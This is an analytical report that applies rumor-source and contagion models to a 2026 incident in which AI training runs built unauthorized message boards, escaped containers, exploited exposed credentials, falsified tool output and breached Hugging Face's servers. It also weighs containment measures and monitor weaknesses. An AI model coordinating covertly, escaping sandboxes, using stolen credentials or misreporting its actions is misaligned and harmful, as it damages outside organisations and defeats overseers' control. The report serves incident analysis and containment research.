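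Shah and Zaman (2011), in *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees*, calculated how often the best guess is right once a rumor has spread widely. On a tree where everyone has the same number of contacts, d, the probability is

d × I(1/(d − 2), (d − 1)/(d − 2)) − (d − 1)

where I is the probability that a random number from the beta distribution with those two parameters is below one half. The formula applies when d is at least 3.

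| Contacts per person | Probability of naming the source |
|---|---|
| 2 (a line) | Approaches 0% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 27% |
| Very many | Approaches 31% |

Rumor centrality picks the most likely source on these trees, so no method that uses only this information can do better. The source is hard to identify from the first transmission onward, because once two people have the rumor, the map looks the same whichever of them had it first. With three contacts per person, the method picks the first and second people to hear the rumor equally often, 25% of the time each.

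Its mistakes are usually close to the source, however. In the same case, it names one of the first four people 81% of the time, even if thousands have heard the rumor. That could be good enough for an investigator who has time to read four transcripts. The probability of naming the source approaches 100% in trees where the number of people at each distance from the source grows more slowly and the source has enough similar branches.

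Loops make the search harder. If three infected people are all in contact with one another, any of them could have infected the other two. *Finding Patient Zero* (2020) calculates that such a triangle can reduce accuracy to one in three, and that after a certain time no algorithm can reliably find the source in a random network. Antulov-Fantulin, Lančić and colleagues (2014), in *Identification of Patient Zero in Static and Temporal Networks*, found that the limits depend mainly on the characteristics of the spreading process.

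Knowing when people met helps a lot. *Individual-based approach to epidemic processes* simulated outbreaks among 113 people whose past contacts had been recorded. Its method found the source more than 80% of the time if the outbreak was not too large, compared with 0.8% for a random guess. This result can't be compared directly with those for trees, since the outbreaks and networks were different. *Finding Patient Zero in Temporal Contact Networks* (2026) describes this difficulty in comparing results as a general problem with research on source detection.

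### Why a shared board hides its source

When every run can read the same board, the map of contacts contains almost no information about where an exploit started. Any of the roughly 700 runs that attacked Hugging Face could have read a post by any other. If every run is connected to every other, they all have the same rumor centrality, and picking one as the source is a random guess with a 0.14% chance of being right.

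Adding the board to the map does not help. The board becomes the center of a star with 700 runs around it and has 700 times the rumor centrality of any run. The method correctly identifies the board, which the investigators already knew about, but the runs are still tied.

A map of which runs actually read which messages would contain more information, but an investigator who has that map usually also has the times.

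### Timestamps and copied text

Timestamps can show where a practice started even when the shape of the network can't. METR never found the transcript of the run that introduced message signing, but timestamps on the board show that a run called CDA23 posted the first public key, about 12 minutes before the next run did. The board also contains evidence of the likely reason, a recent case of accidental impersonation.

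The earliest timestamp identifies only the earliest surviving record. METR could not tell, for instance, whether PHASEONE[big] had worked out the container escape it posted on its own or had mostly assembled it from other runs' results.

Copied text can help fill gaps in the record of which run copied from which. Scholars reconstruct a manuscript's family tree from shared copying errors, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. Code has similar marks, such as an unusual variable name, an unnecessary line or a bug. If run C's code contains a bug that run B introduced into run A's version, C probably copied from B. Investigators can often work this out even when the timestamps are unreliable.

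Copies of one AI model write more alike than two scribes do, so ordinary similarities between their messages are weak evidence of copying. In July, runs on both message boards wrote that the key to computing flags was public and that a paper confirmed it. The wording is so close that one message could be a copy of the other, but two copies of one model that had read the same paper could also have written them independently. METR doesn't know when the messages on the earlier board were written, so any copying could have gone in either direction.

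Arbitrary details are better evidence of copying. Nearly every message on the main board began with "zz". A run would have had little reason to choose that prefix unless it had seen others use it or wanted its message to appear first in the list. The founder may have borrowed the prefix too. METR notes that the founder saw a software repository called "zzhacked" when it first came across that part of the server.

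A lab can also measure how distinctive a detail is by giving the same task to many isolated runs and counting how often the detail appears. A shared variable name is almost worthless as evidence of copying if 30% of the isolated runs choose it, but strong evidence if none of 1,000 does.

### The origins of the message boards

OpenAI's account of the first board begins on May 8, when a run in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online documents it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, but left a stray file there. Four days later, a run in a different training experiment posted its request for a missing protein database file.

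The stray file showed that runs could write to the server, but it wasn't a message, and OpenAI does not report that the second run had seen it. It also wasn't the first such file, since the timeline at the end of OpenAI's report dates the first file written by an agent to April 20.

The origin of the first board therefore depends on the case definition. The earliest known case is from April 20 if a case is any run that wrote a file to the server, from May 12 if the run must have written to other runs, and from May 13 at the earliest if it must have responded to another run's note.

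July also has more than one candidate for the primary case. When PHASEONE10841 founded the main board, another board had already been active for about five hours, and PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it. PHASEONE10841 is the primary case for the main board, but the unidentified founder of the earlier board is the better candidate for unauthorized messaging as a whole.

The cause may go back even further, since both founders may have inherited the inclination through training. A search for the July primary case would stop at July 8 because the new server had no older messages, but a search for the cause would continue into the training records.

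### The origins of the Hugging Face attack

The attack has at least five possible starting points.

| Case definition | Earliest known case |
|---|---|
| Used a Hugging Face credential that someone had exposed online | An unnamed run in training, May 13 |
| Looked for such credentials during the July tests | PHASEONE10841, July 9, about 08:00 |
| Found working credentials during the July tests | 38148c, July 10, about 09:40 |
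| Read files from a Hugging Face server | 38148c, July 11, about 04:40 |
| Executed a command on a Hugging Face server | JAN183411, July 11, about 16:00 |

The May 13 run searched for the missing protein file and guessed that its task might have come from Hugging Face. On May 26, runs found six more exposed credentials and used them to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July attack, so including these runs would combine two incidents that may have only a model's tendencies in common.

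Run 38148c is the most likely discoverer of the decisive technique, but hundreds of runs joined only after CURRENT posted its reproduction. An investigator who traced the copied code back from a typical attacker might stop at CURRENT and miss the discoverer.

OpenAI reports that an agent had already confirmed that the method could work before any run used it on Hugging Face's servers. It does not say whether the same agent later executed the first command there. If a different agent did, the discoverer would not count as a case under a definition that requires execution.

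### A small complete example

The mailboxes on the main board show these distinctions on a scale that is easy to follow.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 9, 21:13 | AIC71C creates a mailbox and announces it, but nobody uses it |
| July 10, about 02:00 | 23619E creates a mailbox and posts instructions |
| July 10, about 07:00 | 23619B leaves a message in it |
| July 10, about 10:00 | A mailbox for H3BLOSC appears |
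| About seven minutes later | Another run inspects H3BLOSC's mailbox and creates its own |

AIC71C was the first run known to have the idea, but METR believes 23619E came up with it independently. Both runs were reacting to the same obstacle, a list of messages that had become too long. In its reasoning, 23619E described its folder as a possible new convention. A few minutes later it tried to answer 23619B through a mailbox, but the mailbox did not exist because no other run had adopted the convention yet.

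The last event is the earliest clear case of copying that METR's search found. The copier reasoned that it would use "this new convention", and its mailbox eventually held 124 items. The copying traces back to H3BLOSC's mailbox, but METR doesn't say where the idea for that mailbox came from. If H3BLOSC had seen 23619E's mailbox, 23619E is the primary case. Otherwise, H3BLOSC was a third inventor and the primary case for this chain.

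The folder names are a weak clue. AIC71C called its folder a "mailbox", while 23619E, H3BLOSC and the copier all used "inbox". This fits the idea that the later folders descended from 23619E's, but "inbox" is such an obvious name that another copy of the same model could easily have chosen it independently. Some later runs used "mailbox", so the first attempt may have had descendants too.

23619B may have adopted the practice before the copier did. It had created its own mailbox by July 11, after using 23619E's, but METR does not give the time.

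### Asking a model which agent was responsible

Investigators who already rely on AI models to search transcripts would also like a model to identify the source. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) studies a related problem called failure attribution. When a team of agents fails at a task, a language model has to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. The paper tests three ways of doing this:

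- The model reads the whole log at once and names the agent and the step.
- The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

Each method has a weakness that grows with the length of the log. Reading everything at once may be impossible, since many of the July transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). Reading step by step gives the model many chances to stop too early. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, it has only about a 14% chance of reaching an error at step 200. Repeated halving needs ten decisions for a log of about a thousand steps, but if each decision is right 90% of the time, all ten will be right only 35% of the time.

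METR's analysis agents did well at matching messages to the runs that wrote them, a task with a definite answer that a search can find. Judging which run started a practice is harder. A model that chose the earliest apparent forgery of tool output would have picked one that METR now thinks was either misdated or not a forgery.

Failure attribution also assumes a single decisive error. The Hugging Face attack needed a credential, a way to read files, a reproduction, an alert and hundreds of runs that took part. A model required to name one agent will do so even when many share responsibility. It would be more useful to ask the model to list every run that contributed something new, with a link to the message or action that supports each claim, so that a person could check the list.

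### When the first case is worth finding

The first case is useful mainly because it shows the conditions that produced it. The runs behind the stray file of May 8, the request of May 12 and the main July board all had tasks that they could not complete as intended, and all could write to a server that other runs used. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new workloads in early July, but within days runs were exchanging messages through folder names, which did not require it. An investigator who studied only the May 12 run might have concluded that the credential was the problem.

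Only the first case's reasoning shows how the behavior begins without encouragement from peers. PHASEONE10841, for example, thought of writing to other runs without knowing about the earlier board. When a later run says it joined because others had, we can learn little from its transcript about why anyone started.

Whether stopping the first run to start a message board would prevent the board depends on how likely the other runs are to start one. Suppose 1,000 runs are stuck, and each has a 0.5% chance of starting a board. There is a 99.3% chance that at least one will, and removing the first run that does barely changes this. If each run has only a 0.01% chance, there is about a 10% chance that any of the other 999 will start a board, so removing the first would probably prevent it. In July, two boards appeared within hours of each other, which suggests that the situation was closer to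 the first case.

Run 38148c may have been harder to replace, since its technique was much more difficult to find than a way to leave messages. But OpenAI's list of events includes a different technique for extracting data from the same Hugging Face servers. Agents developed it in parallel and had it working about ten hours later. It returned only a small piece of the server's memory, so it might not have led to the same attack. Removing 38148c before it posted anything could have given Hugging Face several more hours, or possibly prevented the worst of the intrusion. Removing it would have achieved very little once CURRENT's reproduction was on the board.

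## Choosing where to stop the spread

Once CURRENT's reproduction was on the board, stopping its author could no longer contain the exploit. OpenAI could still have closed the board, stopped the readers or launched fewer new runs, and Hugging Face could have revoked the stolen credentials. Each of these actions targets a *containment point*, a place where someone can interrupt the spread, and each changes a different quantity in the contagion models.

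| Containment point | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Close the shared channel | How often runs read posts | Runs that already have the exploit |
| Clean the channel | The number of usable posts | Authors that can post again |
| Revoke credentials | The chance that a post leads to adoption, which falls to zero for a dead password | Other credentials, and ways to make new ones |
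| Patch the flaw | The same chance, and the rate of independent discovery | Other flaws |
| Stop influential runs | The number of new posts and assignments | Their old posts |
| Stop all runs | The number of adopters and of susceptible runs | Posts that the next batch can read |
| Delay launches | The supply of susceptible runs | Runs already working |
| Make agents less ready to adopt | The chance of adoption per exposure, or the number of peers a run needs to see | The channel and the exploit |
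| Remove impossible tasks | The share of runs with a reason to cheat | Runs that cheat on tasks that are merely hard |

Most of these measures work poorly alone, for the reasons given in the last column. For example, on July 19 a third model's runs used a signing key that was still in the package server's cache after most of the earlier runs had exited. A lab that stops every run therefore also has to clean the channel before it launches new ones.

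### How much spread a lab has to prevent

Let R be the exploit's reproduction number. If a lab makes a share v of the runs unable to adopt, each adopter causes only R(1 − v) further adoptions. The outbreak shrinks once this is below one, so v has to be greater than

1 − 1/R

This is 50% if R is 2, 75% if R is 4 and 90% if R is 10. The same formula gives the share of transmissions to block if the lab works on the channel instead of the runs.

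An outbreak just below the threshold can still do a lot of damage. If 100 runs have adopted an exploit and each now causes 0.9 further adoptions, the next generations add 90, 81, 73 and so on, about 900 more in total if enough susceptible runs remain.

Reservoirs can make the required share almost unattainable. In the earlier example, a run caused six adoptions through direct messages and 144 through a post that stayed up for three days. Its reproduction number was 150, so the lab would have to prevent 99.3% of the adoptions. Blocking every direct message would still leave 144. Deleting the post at once would leave six, so the lab would also have to block more than five in six of the direct transmissions.

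The formula also assumes the protected runs are scattered at random. Suppose R is 4 and a lab protects 800 of 1,000 runs, more than the 75% the formula requires. If the other 200 share a project folder and exchange messages only with one another, each adopter among them still reaches four susceptible runs, and the exploit spreads through the folder as it would have without any protection.

For complex contagion, a reproduction number measured from one adopter can be close to zero even though fifty adopters together would start a large outbreak. The useful threshold is then the critical mass, and the lab aims to keep the number of visible adopters below it.

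### When a few runs cause most of the spread

Uneven spreading can make containment easier than the formula implies. In the contact-tracing example, nine of the ten authors each led one run to adopt an exploit and the tenth led eleven, for an average of two. At that average, the formula requires stopping half of the authors. Stopping only the tenth lowers the average to 0.9, which is enough to contain the spread, but it is difficult to recognize that author before it posts.

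Epidemiologists call this pattern *superspreading*. In *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005) measured it with a number k, which is smaller when fewer people cause most of the infections. They estimated k at 0.16 for the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore. If R is 2 and everyone is equally infectious, an outbreak that starts with one case has about a 20% chance of dying out by luck. If k is 0.16, the chance is about 84%, because most people infect nobody. They also found that isolating some people completely works better than making everyone a little less infectious, even when both measures reduce R equally.

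A lab with thousands of runs can't rely on exploits dying out by chance. If 20 runs independently start spreading an exploit, and each start has an 84% chance of dying out, the chance that at least one keeps spreading is 97%. An exploit in a permanent post can also survive a long series of readers that don't pass it on.

The July board had one obvious candidate for early removal. METR estimates that PHASEONE[big], the run that took over the founder's notes, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and dropped to about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators were busier. Nine of the 30 runs that METR sampled received work that led back to it, but the sample is small, so the true share of runs could be from about 15% to 49%.

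We can't tell from either figure how much activity would have stopped without PHASEONE[big], because other runs could have handed out the same work. METR describes a team in which one run, B, was responsible for a file in the server's cache. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Another run, D, hesitated because the team's rule allowed only B to write there. It then looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and uploaded its own copy. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over. So at least some jobs on the board could continue without the run in charge.

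PHASEONE[big]'s large budget was one useful clue that OpenAI had in advance. A lab knows every run's budget at launch, so it could give the longest runs the strictest isolation without guessing which would become leaders.

### Closing the board after an hour

How much a fast response helps depends on which curve the early spread follows. The reservoir and logistic curves fitted earlier to METR's counts of posters both reach 53 at three hours, but they differ before then.

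| Board closed after | Posters by then, reservoir curve | Posters by then, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12 | 2 |
| 1 hour | 23 | 5 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 22 |
| 3 hours | 53 | 53 |

On the reservoir curve, new posters arrive fastest at the start, at about 26 an hour. Closing the board after one hour would be too late to stop about a quarter of the 94 runs that would eventually have joined. On the logistic curve, growth peaks after about two and a half hours, at around 32 new posters an hour. Closing the board within an hour would therefore prevent nearly all of the spread, but by three hours most of the growth has already happened.

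A lab that doesn't know which curve applies should plan for the reservoir curve, because it leaves less time. That curve also gives the higher estimate of how many runs know other runs exist, 23 rather than five, and a larger group is more likely to start another board.

The launch schedule may have mattered even more than response time, since many of the runs that took part came from the batches OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11. Holding back those batches would have kept many runs away from the board, even if no one had found it. Some of the runs already working would still have joined later, so the two curves' ceilings don't estimate how large the board would have grown without those batches.

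### What happened after four interventions

Several events in 2026 resemble experiments in containment, although nobody designed them as experiments and each changed more than one thing.

The first was a decision not to intervene. When the June 27 alert led responders to the ExploitGym evaluation, runs had already had administrator access to the package server for several hours. According to OpenAI, they first executed commands through the server's plugins on June 29, and they continued until the server failed on July 4. Stopping the evaluation on June 27 would probably have prevented that week of activity by those runs. It would not have removed the board or the credential that other workloads shared, and OpenAI stopped no similar evaluation that could serve as a comparison, so the wider effect is unknown.

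On July 5 and 6, OpenAI replaced the server, which wiped the board, and tightened access to the new server. The barriers lasted for very different lengths of time, measured from the start of METR's earliest run at about 21:00 on July 7.

| Ability | Runs regained it | Time after METR's earliest run started |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the internet | July 8, 00:06 | 3 hours |
| Leaving messages | July 8, 16:01 | 19 hours |
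| Administrator access to the server | July 13, 08:46 | 5½ days |

The patch for administrator access lasted longest. OpenAI's timeline mentions later attempts that failed, and the runs eventually needed a different, previously unknown flaw. Messaging returned quickly because it required only the ability to create folders. The comparison is rough because the runs may have tried harder for some abilities than for others.

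The wipe is also a poor test of whether deleting messages works, because the new runs may have inherited a tendency to look for others through training. OpenAI's timeline records a two-way exchange between agents on a second package server on June 17. To find out whether a deletion worked, investigators need to check every place where copies could survive.

The mass exit at about 01:30 on July 12 removed all eleven of the attack's leading coordinators and a large fraction of the other runs on the board. Activity fell sharply, but this is weaker evidence for stopping influential runs than it seems, because some of the most serious intrusions came later. Runs collected more of Hugging Face's credentials that afternoon, joined its private company network at about 23:00, and downloaded its source code at 00:50 on July 13, more than 23 hours after the coordinators had gone.

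The remaining runs could use access that others had already gained, and the instructions were still on the board. Activity and the harm it does can therefore move in opposite directions. We can't tell from the exit what removing only the coordinators would have done, because ordinary runs disappeared at the same time. The attack had also failed to produce clues about the scorer, which gave the remaining runs less reason to continue.

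Hugging Face locked out the remaining runs on July 13 and asked Modal to close the rented environment they were using. The runs' reasoning shows the lockout taking effect. One considered making a new credential but decided to wait. Another thought the errors came from an overloaded service and planned to try again later. A third posted to the board that a credential had stopped working, so news of the lockout spread through the same channel as the exploits had.

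But activity had already fallen by then, and the period METR investigated ended the same day. Runs were also turning to OpenAI's package server, though the published times don't show whether the lockout caused this. The board stayed open, and METR found that a later set of runs rediscovered it after July 13.

Closing it properly took much more work. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that runs had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the runs had created. It then blocked the package server for research workloads and later removed it from that environment. Stopping all runs is also hard without a complete list of what is running. OpenAI had reported all workloads of the research model's family shut down by July 23, but on July 29 it found another version still running with little traffic.

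### Measures for simple and complex contagion

Partial measures reduce adoption more when agents must see an exploit from several peers before adopting it. Suppose four peers have posted about an exploit, and a filter has a 50% chance of hiding each peer's post from a given agent. If each visible post has an independent 50% chance of persuading the agent, the filter reduces the chance of adoption from 94% to 68%. If the agent adopts the exploit only after seeing posts from at least three peers, the filter reduces the chance from 100% to 31%.

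The two models therefore favor different measures. The ratings below follow from the models and have not come from trials on live agents.

| Measure | If one exposure is enough | If runs need to see several peers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete most of the posts | Weak: one working copy can supply everyone | Strong if few adopters remain visible | Filtering, and useful messages lost by mistake |
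| Hide who has joined | Almost useless against a working password | Strong | Harder coordination for authorized teams of agents |
| Split runs into small groups | Strong if nothing crosses between groups | Weaker: members can reinforce one another | A separate server for each group |
| Close the channel and delete its contents | Strong | Strong | Runs cannot install packages until a replacement is ready |
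| Patch the flaw or revoke the credential | Strong for that exploit | Strong for that exploit | Interruptions for legitimate users |
| Stop all runs and clean up before relaunching | Strong | Strong | Lost work in every run |
| Remove impossible tasks | Strong | Strong | Fewer hard tasks to measure progress |

The July evidence suggests that knowledge of an exploit spread as a simple contagion, while joining the attack may have spread as a complex one. A lab facing that uncertainty should start with the last four measures, because they don't depend on which model is right. It makes sense to also hide which runs have joined, but not as a substitute for those measures, because a run that finds a working password can use it without any others joining.

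Removing impossible tasks looks especially promising, since nearly all the tasks that runs discussed on the board were unsolved. But some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be possible, and removing those would discard the tasks most likely to show that a new model is better than the last. A lab could instead let a run exit by reporting that its task seems impossible. The lab would have to check a sample of these reports, because models could otherwise learn to give up on anything difficult.

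Smaller reasoning budgets would also help, since runs with larger ones joined the board more often. But OpenAI gave the runs large budgets to find the limits of the models' abilities, and testing with a small budget could make a dangerous model look safe.

### Defenses that researchers have tested

Of the defenses that have been tested, changing the agent's instructions takes the least effort. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary tests, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. The agent's description had a similarly large effect on the small models that Banerjee and Moghaddas tested.

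A hundredfold reduction would be very valuable under simple contagion. If it lowered the chance of adoption per exposure from 10% to 0.1%, a run exposed to an exploit twenty times would have a 2% chance of adopting it instead of 88%. Among 1,200 such runs, about 24 would still adopt it. OpenAI's report also doesn't say whether the tested runs could read messages from peers that had already decided to attack, in which case the instructions would have to counteract the influence of those peers.

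Another defense has a second model review an agent's actions before they happen. OpenAI's "auto-review" mode does this for actions that need special permission, and can block them or ask the user. OpenAI later applied it to a set of runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Such a review could stop a run at the point of adoption, however persuasive the board was. But flagging an action in an old transcript is easier than stopping a live agent, which can respond to a refusal by trying something else.

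OpenAI has also tested *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which one model reads another's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the runs breached Hugging Face. But it improved its detection after studying this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar one. Alerts also have to lead to action, and the one on June 27 did not.

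In the experiments with contagious text, ideas spread less well when the first agent could reach only one teammate, and planted text degraded when assistants reworded it. A lab could imitate this rewording by having a model rewrite every message on a shared channel. That might remove an instruction to pass the text on, but a password that survived the rewriting would still work.

### Lost research and false alarms

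OpenAI's response has increased its computing needs and delayed training. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, with the new monitoring, a job that used to need five machines now needs the equivalent of six. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models bound for release, and a continuing hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run. OpenAI was responding both to the incident and to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach what OpenAI classes as a "critical" level of hacking ability.

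The disruption from a false alarm depends mostly on how many runs it pauses. Suppose a monitor checks 50,000 harmless runs and wrongly flags one in a thousand, raising 50 false alarms. The lab loses 25 hours of running time if each alarm pauses one run for half an hour, but 25,000 hours if each pauses a batch of 1,000 runs for that long.

Staff will be reluctant to use the switch when a false alarm is so expensive, but pausing a single run is not enough once its exploit is on a board. Blocking the shared channel while they investigate could be a good compromise. No run could read the exploit during the block, and many runs can work for half an hour without installing anything new. The lab would need to keep a copy of the channel for investigators.

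### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's August plan addressed several containment points. It required high-risk code to run in stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network control, and called for removing any route around those controls through shared services. OpenAI also planned to train models to resist messages from unverified channels, and to escalate an incident if separate runs coordinated without authorization.

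The plan also changed who has to justify a decision. OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, an evaluation continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary. If the monitor had flagged the first message immediately and both steps had taken the full half hour, the July board would have had about 23 posters when work paused on the reservoir curve, or five on the logistic curve.

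On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a lab should have to document its safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said OpenAI is still working toward full *safety cases*, the structured arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use.

Containment was still failing at about that time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection.

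Taking training runs offline protects companies like Hugging Face better than it prevents spread among the runs. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described using the company's strongest models to attack its new defenses. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is encouraging that OpenAI looked for such channels and published the result. The result also suggests that a lab should expect runs to find a channel its engineers missed.

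The most direct answer to the failures of June and July is a central off switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a monitor or a person marks a job as stopped, and the software that runs the model rejects the job's next request for output. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions must first expire. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until Control Room is working again. The system covers all frontier research jobs, and OpenAI is extending it to others.

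On either curve, the July board would have had no more than one or two posters after 35 seconds, but those seconds are counted from when someone orders a halt. An OpenAI team first noticed the messages in late May, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until eight weeks later, in July. Faster switching would have saved almost none of that time. Stopping a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop background programs a run has left behind, like the one that posted to the July board hours after its author's transcript ended.

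These measures have had little outside review. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the plans for fixing them, so METR neither endorses nor rejects them in its report. Two of its findings are still relevant to monitoring. Agents in the runs put much effort into falsifying their actions but little into disguising their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not read it. METR isn't sure why they assumed this, and monitoring would become much less reliable if later models stopped doing so. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A monitor that did the same could accept an agent's excuse for an attack and never order the halt.
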